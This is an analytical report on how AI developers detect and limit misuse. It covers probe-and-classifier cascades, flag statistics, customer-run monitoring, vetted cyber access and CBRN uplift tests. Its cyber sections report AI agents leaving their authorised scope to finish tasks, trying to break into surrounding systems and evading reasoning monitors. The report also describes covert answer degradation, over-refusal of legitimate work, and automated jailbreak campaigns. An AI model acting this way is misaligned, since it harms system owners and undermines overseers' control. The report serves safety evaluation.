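To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier scores all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of it. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Researchers call this arrangement a cascade.

The final version uses a probe in place of the small classifier. A probe reuses activations that the assistant computes anyway. After each token t, it calculates

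zₜ = w · ψₜ + b, and p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where ψₜ is a long list of the assistant's activations from all its layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

A probe has to score text as it arrives, but each training label describes a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open with an innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that paragraph as suspicious. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to e raised to the averaged score. A passage that scores +2 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4, so the innocent opening has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange,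 the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives a score of +2 and the classifier −4, the combined score is −0.7. With a blocking threshold of zero, the exchange would go through, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

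The researchers compared four systems. The costs are for the classifiers alone, with the older design set at 100:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
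| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The same announcement describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the like-for-like drop is about a third, because the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when the researchers rebuilt it for their own tests. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged during a month of "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this share is close to the false-positive rate.

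In 1,736 hours of red-teaming, the final system showed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No method drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a strong result, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate the true rate well. If the final system were only as robust as the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 independent attempts would still yield at most one vulnerability about half the time. The questions and bounties also changed during the research. The paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

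### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a system handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A second stage, perhaps a slower model or a team of reviewers, then checks everything the first has flagged. It keeps 95% of the true flags and clears 98% of the false ones. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.05%.)

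| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

About 98 in 100 flags from the first stage are false, because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. The second stage removes enough false flags to make the list usable, but it also misses about five more harmful exchanges. It can't recover the five that the first stage missed, because it checks only the exchanges that the first stage flagged.

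If the developer measured the 95% and 98% on ordinary traffic, the calculation assumes conditional independence. This means that among harmless exchanges, the second stage is as accurate on those the first stage misjudged as on the others, and the same is true among harmful exchanges. In practice, if one classifier wrongly flags a virology lecture, another probably will too. If the second stage cleared only 80% of the false flags, 1,000 would remain and 8% of the final list would be harmful. A developer can avoid the assumption by measuring the second stage on exchanges the first has flagged.

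Using different kinds of classifier should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other. The probe's errors are therefore more independent of an external classifier's, though not fully independent. The finding covers attacks, not false alarms on ordinary traffic.

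Recall is also a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Checking each attempt separately cannot solve this, so the developer needs to detect repeated failed attempts.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer. If the flag comes before the assistant answers, the user gets a refusal, and if it comes later, the answer stops partway.

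Another option is to answer flagged requests with a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology went to Claude Opus 4.8. For the current Fable models, Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and requests for offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning fail without being sent to another model. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

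Falling back to a weaker model inconveniences an innocent user much less than a refusal does, and a malicious user gets only what the weaker model would have provided anyway under its own safeguards. But it makes the product harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

A third response was to make answers deliberately less effective without telling the user, as Fable 5 did at launch for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologised for this hidden safeguard, and these requests now fall back visibly too. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but would rather Anthropic had dropped this category of refusals.

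Flags can also lead to human review or an account ban. Banning people after a single flag would be a bad policy, because at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an innocent user who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Waiting for repeated flags seems much fairer, since the chance of three or more is only 1.4%. But these figures again assume that false flags are independent. A toxicologist's harmless messages resemble one another, and if one sets off the classifier, many others probably will. Someone therefore needs to read the flagged messages before banning the user.

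To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for certain requests that a classifier blocks before the model gives any answer. The charge applies only in categories where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest, but a user whose request is blocked by mistake in those categories still pays.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse cannot be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept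 stolen credentials between sessions.

A system can find patterns across time and accounts only if the exchanges are stored. Anthropic had agreed with many businesses not to keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, it checked each request separately and kept only the classifiers' results. From 9 June 2026, it required them to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5 or similarly capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do.

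Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot accept this, because rules restrict who may see their data. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which it set out in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
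2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login details.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers.
4. The customer's security team looks up the flagged conversations and investigates. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, it then reports back to Anthropic.

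The public beta opened on 23 November 2026. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1, the strongest public models, without storage, and therefore without the monitoring it considered necessary for those models.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing", which sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal but not the conversation itself.

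One advantage of customer-run review is that a bank's own staff can tell better than Anthropic whether an employee's odd request is part of the job. It also moves work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that "the alert queue is now yours to staff", and a company with a small security team may leave alerts unread. The design also relies on the customer being honest. It works much better for a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password than for a front company whose managers are the attackers, because those managers would receive the alerts. Restricting the system to eligible organisations reduces that risk, but the safeguard then depends partly on vetting customers well.

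### Cost, delay, privacy and mistaken blocks

Cost was a reasonable objection to classifiers in 2025, when Anthropic's added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model. OpenAI wrote in October of that year that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. Probes and cascades have since largely solved this problem for developers who run their own models. They help less when a company uses a classifier with another developer's closed model, because the company has no access to the model's activations.

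The delay a check adds depends on when it runs. A probe adds almost no delay, and a streaming classifier can work while the user reads. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is slower and sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user gets the answer before the check finishes. This is fine for deciding whether to investigate an account, but it works poorly for a dangerous recipe, which the user may already have copied. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner.

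Privacy critics are right that account monitoring requires stored conversations, and that a promise not to read them protects privacy less than not storing them. Letting the customer keep the data and the encryption keys addresses much of this objection, but the provider's software still reads the text. This arrangement is also designed for organisations. Anthropic routinely stores consumers' conversations, and an individual with a medical question can't ask for the terms that a hospital gets.

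Mistaken blocks are the hardest of these problems because they mainly affect people whose work involves sensitive subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Anthropic argues that broad safeguards allowed an earlier release. It also offers verified professionals looser limits on some models and narrows the rules over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. So most of the earlier fallbacks came from Anthropic's choice of which requests to restrict, and better rules could remove them without a new kind of classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no recall figure.

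## Cybersecurity requests

Security professionals are often blocked by mistake because they ask for much the same things as attackers. A company that wants to know whether a flaw in its web server is serious may write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and run it against the server. A criminal could write the same program but would lack authorisation, meaning permission from whoever is responsible for the computer. The law in many countries makes the same distinction. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer. A harm policy that follows the law therefore depends on whether the user has authorisation, which is seldom clear from the conversation.

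### Authorisation as the dividing line

An administrator might ask a model how a software flaw works after the software's maker has published and fixed it. Explaining the flaw doesn't involve accessing anyone's computer, so authorisation is irrelevant. Attackers can also use the explanation, since many owners are slow to install fixes, but they can usually read the same details elsewhere. Developers only have to decide how much detail the model should give, for example whether it should describe the flaw or supply a working exploit.

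Next, the administrator asks the model to check her own server for the flaw and to confirm it by breaking in. This is legitimate if the server is hers, but anyone can claim that. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often require applicants to place a particular file on the site, and an AI developer could ask for the same evidence. But the file would show only that the user controls the server, not that she owns it, because an intruder who had already broken in could place it there.

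Finally, a user asks for the same test on a hospital's network. Unlike an extortionist, a professional tester would have a contract that lists which machines to test and when. If the model mistakes an extortionist for a professional, the hospital suffers. Refusing is a sensible default here, although it also turns away professionals.

The code may be identical in the last two cases, so labelling the content instead of the intent works badly here, although it works fairly well for a burglary plan. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a tool that gets past a computer's password protections and reads the browser's saved cookies, with no mention of whose computer it was for. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused, and its specialist model for approved security researchers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, wrote the tool. Either response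 could be right, depending on who is asking and which computer the tool is for.

### Whether filtering can remove the skill

Reflection AI says in its assessment of cyber offence that it curated Beam's training data to exclude exploit collections, malware source code and attackers' working methods. This is hard to reconcile with its description of pretraining filters, where it leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future models. Both statements could be true if the company avoided adding known exploit collections but did not search the web pages in its training data for similar material, or if it excluded such material only from later training. The company does not say which is the case.

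Beam still learned a fair amount about attacking computers, despite the material excluded from its training data. The security company Irregular supplied 50 challenges in which a model has to break into an isolated test machine and retrieve hidden text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Reflection AI calls this reliable handling of routine exploitation. That description is generous, because most of the models the company tested solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the long scenarios that require a whole attack. To show what its data curation achieved, Reflection AI would need to compare Beam with a version trained without it, like the unfiltered model in the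 *Deep Ignorance* experiments on biology.

Data filtering will probably do little to keep models from learning attack skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly sees these skills emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A programmer who works out why a strange input crashes a program has already done much of the work of finding a security flaw. Removing that ability would remove much of what makes a coding model useful.

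GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training on security tasks. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better on a harder benchmark under standard conditions and in a test of finding and reporting flaws. Sol therefore already had most of the ability. The extra training had a very large effect on the model's willingness to help, as the refusal figures below show.

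Filtering might still remove narrower knowledge, such as how particular criminal groups hide their tools, which a model is less likely to work out from ordinary code. Moonshot AI, for example, filtered hacking-related material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But defenders need that knowledge too. An analyst taking apart a piece of malware gets better help from a model trained on examples of malware.

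### Refusals under repeated attack

In Reflection AI's conversational tests, Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful cyber requests, the same as its average across all categories. This was the highest rate among the open-weight models compared, ahead of Muse Glimmer (87.8%), Kimi K3 (67.0%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (36.9%). The company breaks down only the harmful requests by category, so these figures don't show how often Beam turns away legitimate security questions. The company left offensive cyber out of its separate tests of harmful actions with tools because realistic simulations were too difficult to build.

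Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested Beam much harder. Its automated attacker, Shade, tried to extract a specific piece of help in each of 100 cyber scenarios, 54 of them malicious and 46 dual-use. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, and a grader marked each answer against a checklist of steps, code and details about the target. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts could succeed in most scenarios. Beam resisted better on biology and chemistry, where attacks succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios.

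Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that draw out a harmful answer. Success per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. If every attempt in a scenario has the same chance p of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 attempts, a p of just 0.35% gives an even chance of a break. The average success rate per attempt can't tell a tester how many scenarios will break, because it also matters how the weaknesses are spread. These two invented models have the same average:

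| | Chance of success per attempt | Average per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness spread evenly | 1% in all 100 scenarios | 1% | about 87 of 100 |
| Weakness concentrated | 10% in ten scenarios, 0% in the other 90 | 1% | about 10 of 100 |

Beam's results look more like the first row. A developer could fix the second model by training it on ten subjects, but would have to improve the first model's resistance on every subject. Shade also learns from its failures, so its attempts are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide.

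The more relevant measure depends on how people access the model. When a company hosts it, each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice the attacker, so a low rate per attempt helps a lot. Someone who has downloaded Beam can try as often as they like without being monitored, so the rate per scenario is more relevant. That rate may still understate the risk, because the person can also retrain the model.

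Some of the breaks may also be less serious than they sound, because nearly half of the scenarios were dual-use and an authorised tester could legitimately have been given some of the same answers.

### Checking the person as well as the request

If the text of a request can't show that the user is authorised, a developer can look for evidence elsewhere. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has had two levels of access since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds specialist models for people who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them.

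OpenAI measured how often each combination completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the system-level safeguards made almost no difference to how often these requests were refused, so nearly all of the refusals must have come from the model's own training. Removing the classifiers therefore isn't enough for a developer who wants to serve specialists, who needs a second model or one that can change its behaviour according to the user. The GPT-5.5-Cyber result shows that this is hard, since people OpenAI had already vetted complained of persistent refusals.

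The table is a poor guide to how often defenders in general get blocked, because OpenAI chose requests near the limit of what it allows. There is little other evidence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no figure. In the outside tests, Claude Fable 5 declined nearly all the cybersecurity questions in one set. The most useful figure would be the share of ordinary, authorised security tasks that fail because of a safeguard, but developers don't seem to publish it.

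To join Daybreak, individuals and organisations go through identity checks and make legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI monitors their use. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts, because a stolen Daybreak account is worth far more to a criminal than an ordinary one.

These checks establish who the user is, but not whether the user may attack a particular server. A vetted employee can still attack a former employer's systems. OpenAI keeps some limits for this reason. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, an earlier version of the programme still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the unauthorised exploitation of third-party systems, even for verified users. But a classifier that enforces the last of these rules has to infer whose system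 it is. Vetting probably helps mainly because users who misuse their access risk their reputation and their contract, which deters most people but not everyone.

The argument for accepting that risk is that defenders can use the access to find flaws and get them fixed. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. An attacker with the same model could presumably find many of the same flaws.

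OpenAI released a successor on 5 November 2026. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

### What the "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating.

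OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. It also scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

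GPT-6 Astra also did better than Sol in outside tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on its long attack scenarios, up from 27% for Sol, although neither model solved any of the hardest challenges on real software and hardware. AISI reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5, also an earlier model, was the second. The network had no active defences, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

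Safeguards that rely on what models cannot yet do are short-lived because AI cyber capability is growing so quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months.

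With weaker models, an attacker still needed expertise to turn the model's help into a break-in, which kept most people out. A model that can carry out the whole attack removes this barrier, so refusals and classifiers have to replace it. Answering a request by mistake now does far more harm, which is a reason to block more, but refusing one by mistake also does more harm, because a defender without the model may face attackers who have a similar one. Together, these risks favour strict defaults with quick, wide access for people who pass the checks. OpenAI has roughly followed this plan, though it opened Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and admits that the safeguards will cause more friction than it wants.

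OpenAI also strengthened the model's own refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. This comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's own score more convincing.

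Astra's refusals also depend on the account. If OpenAI considers a user high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and monitoring covers multiple conversations from that user. This suits cybersecurity better than a single boundary for everyone, since the right answer to a request can depend on who is asking. But a researcher whom the system wrongly marks as high-risk may get worse answers to everything in their field.

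### When the model exceeds its authorisation

An AI agent can also break the rules without a malicious user. A customer may authorise it to test one machine, and it may attack another because that is the easiest way to finish the job. Gray Swan gave Beam exercises of this kind. Beam stayed within the permitted scope in all five episodes where it could finish the task that way, but left it in four of the five where it could not. Five episodes of each type is very few, but the pattern suggests that Beam kept to the limit mainly when it could still finish the task.

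OpenAI's "Critical" rating therefore requires protection against the model as well as its users, both before and after release. In OpenAI's tests with tempting but forbidden shortcuts, Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. However, AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The most likely explanation is that Astra learned to respect the kinds of limit that OpenAI's training and tests emphasised, but did not fully extend this to a different kind. OpenAI added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop suspicious tasks, but found that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when told to.

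The account checks and monitors don't apply to a model that people run on their own hardware. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading closed models in AISI's internal cyber tests, and the gap was narrower in the later tests. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, vetting will have given defenders a head start measured in months, and its value will depend on how many flaws they fix in that time.

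## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons could kill very large numbers of people, so developers have to judge the risk that a model would help someone make one. They can't test this by letting someone make a nerve agent or an engineered virus, the way they can test hacking ability by having a model attack a practice network. Real attacks with such weapons are also too rare to learn much from, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence.

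Permission is also a weaker assurance of safety here than in cybersecurity, because a virologist with funding, a licence and good intentions can still create something dangerous. Much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary science. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

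Most of the public evidence concerns biology. Reflection AI, for example, measured Beam's biological and chemical knowledge, but for radiological and nuclear weapons it reports only whether the model would help.

### Uplift

Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could already do:

uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with the other sources alone)

Uplift differs from a model's knowledge, which is whether it can produce the right answer, and from its willingness, which is whether it gives that answer to someone who asks. A knowledgeable and willing model provides no uplift when it repeats a design the user already has. A model can provide uplift without answering any forbidden question, by helping a beginner through routine laboratory problems. A website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway, but Anthropic expects that a sufficiently advanced model could,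 partly by supplying know-how that specialists rarely write down.

The size of the uplift depends on what the model is compared with. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. Reflection AI's "Limited" rating compares Beam only with other open-weight models. That is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would not withdraw the others. But any model, however dangerous, can pass if its competitors are equally dangerous, and if every developer reasons this way, nobody takes responsibility for the overall level of danger.

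### What the proxies measure

Direct tests are impossible, so researchers use proxies, which measure something safer that a weapon-maker would also need. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). *Deep Ignorance* used its biology part to check a data filter. The chemistry part has 408 questions with four options each. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material or needed for it, and leave out anything too sensitive to publish.

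The model doesn't write an answer. The test program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, so a model trained to refuse has no opportunity to do so. Beam scored 62.4%, and the open-weight models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it should score

k + 0.25(1 − k)

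On that assumption, Beam knew about 50% of the answers, the weakest model 45% and the strongest, GLM-5.3, 71%.

Reflection AI describes Beam's result as limited, which is fair as a comparison. It also concludes, partly from this test, that Beam's chemical knowledge doesn't go beyond general, publicly available science. WMDP can't support that conclusion, because it contains only questions its makers thought safe to publish, and a score on those questions doesn't measure what else a model knows. The score also doesn't show whether the model would help a person who asked, or whether it could combine separate facts into a workable plan.

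Beam's standing also changes with the test. These are its results on four biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation:

| Test | Subject | Beam | Rank among 13 open-weight models | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
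| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 61% | 1st | 31% |

The top five models in the last row are within one percentage point of each other, so first place there means little. In every test except World-Class Biology, the model must select every correct statement and no wrong ones. With just four statements there are 15 possible selections, so guessing would succeed less than 7% of the time. A score of 61% here is therefore a much stronger result than 62.4% on WMDP. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, even though the experts answered questions from their own fields.

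Answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than carrying one out, so these results do not show that anyone who downloads an open-weight model gains the equivalent of an expert virologist. The tests can also understate the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a model combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that neither shows alone.

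### Trials with people

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that stand in for a demanding virology procedure. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

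Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner what healthy cells look like.

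The procedure was much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on beginners, but it can't exclude a moderate one. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are further obstacles for a real attacker.

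The laboratory trial's bigger limitation is its date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also says that the company's 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models. Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic's announcement attributes its uplift finding to capability assessments but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't compare the finding with the trial's results.

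Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial that involved only written plans. Twenty people with no background in science or engineering had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

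Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The zeros are reassuring, but everyone in the trial used a model, so it can't measure uplift over the internet or a library. Five hours is also far less than a determined attacker would spend. The trial is better evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, though 20 people are too few to establish that either.

### How often models refuse

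Willingness is much easier to measure. These are the shares of harmful requests that some of the models in Reflection AI's conversational tests refused or redirected:

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 87.4% | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Beam | 83.3% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.7% | 73.6% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 75.3% | 67.7% |
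| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.4% | 48.0% | 29.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the lowest rate in all three categories, and Beam is first or second in each. But biology is Beam's weakest of the 15 categories, and every model in the comparison except Muse Glimmer did worse on biological weapons than on chemical ones. A likely reason is that harmful biology requests look more like ordinary research. GLM-5.3, which has the highest WMDP chemistry score, answered about a quarter of the harmful chemistry requests, so refusal training matters more for some models than for others.

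Beam did considerably worse on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals. It refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of 144 harmless ones. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%, and no other model more than 35.9%. Beam refused slightly fewer of the requests about catastrophic harm (62.9%) than of those about legitimate research that someone could exploit (67.3%), when it should have refused more. BioTIER, like Reflection AI's own tests, counts even a partial answer as a failure, so the failures overstate how much real help Beam gave. Still, the drop from 83.3% to 64.6% is large, and a developer who had run only the first test would have been too confident.

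Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in most of the cyber scenarios but in fewer than half of the 50 biology and 50 chemistry scenarios. To count as a success, an answer had to earn about 70% of the points on a checklist of practical details. Reflection AI says that Beam "held up strongly", but "fewer than half" could still mean 20 scenarios out of 50. Some of the chemistry scenarios may concern explosives or illegal drugs, which Gray Swan included in that category.

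### The blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever. In gain-of-function research, scientists genetically alter an organism to create or enhance a biological property. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

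There is a good case for helping. The disease has no licensed treatment, the research could lead to vaccines, and nothing in the published account shows that the scientists were breaking the law or meant any harm. The case for refusing is that a more dangerous virus, whoever makes it, could escape in an accident, or somebody else could use the results. Asking the scientists about their intent may not help, even if they answer honestly. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science.

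When Anthropic investigated, it found a reseller's platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and soon began using more permissive models for the prompts that Claude would refuse. The research went ahead even though the classifier had stopped the original request. Claude later helped edit the written results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

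Anthropic published four other cases along with this one, and its classifiers treated them quite differently:

| Research | What the classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing |
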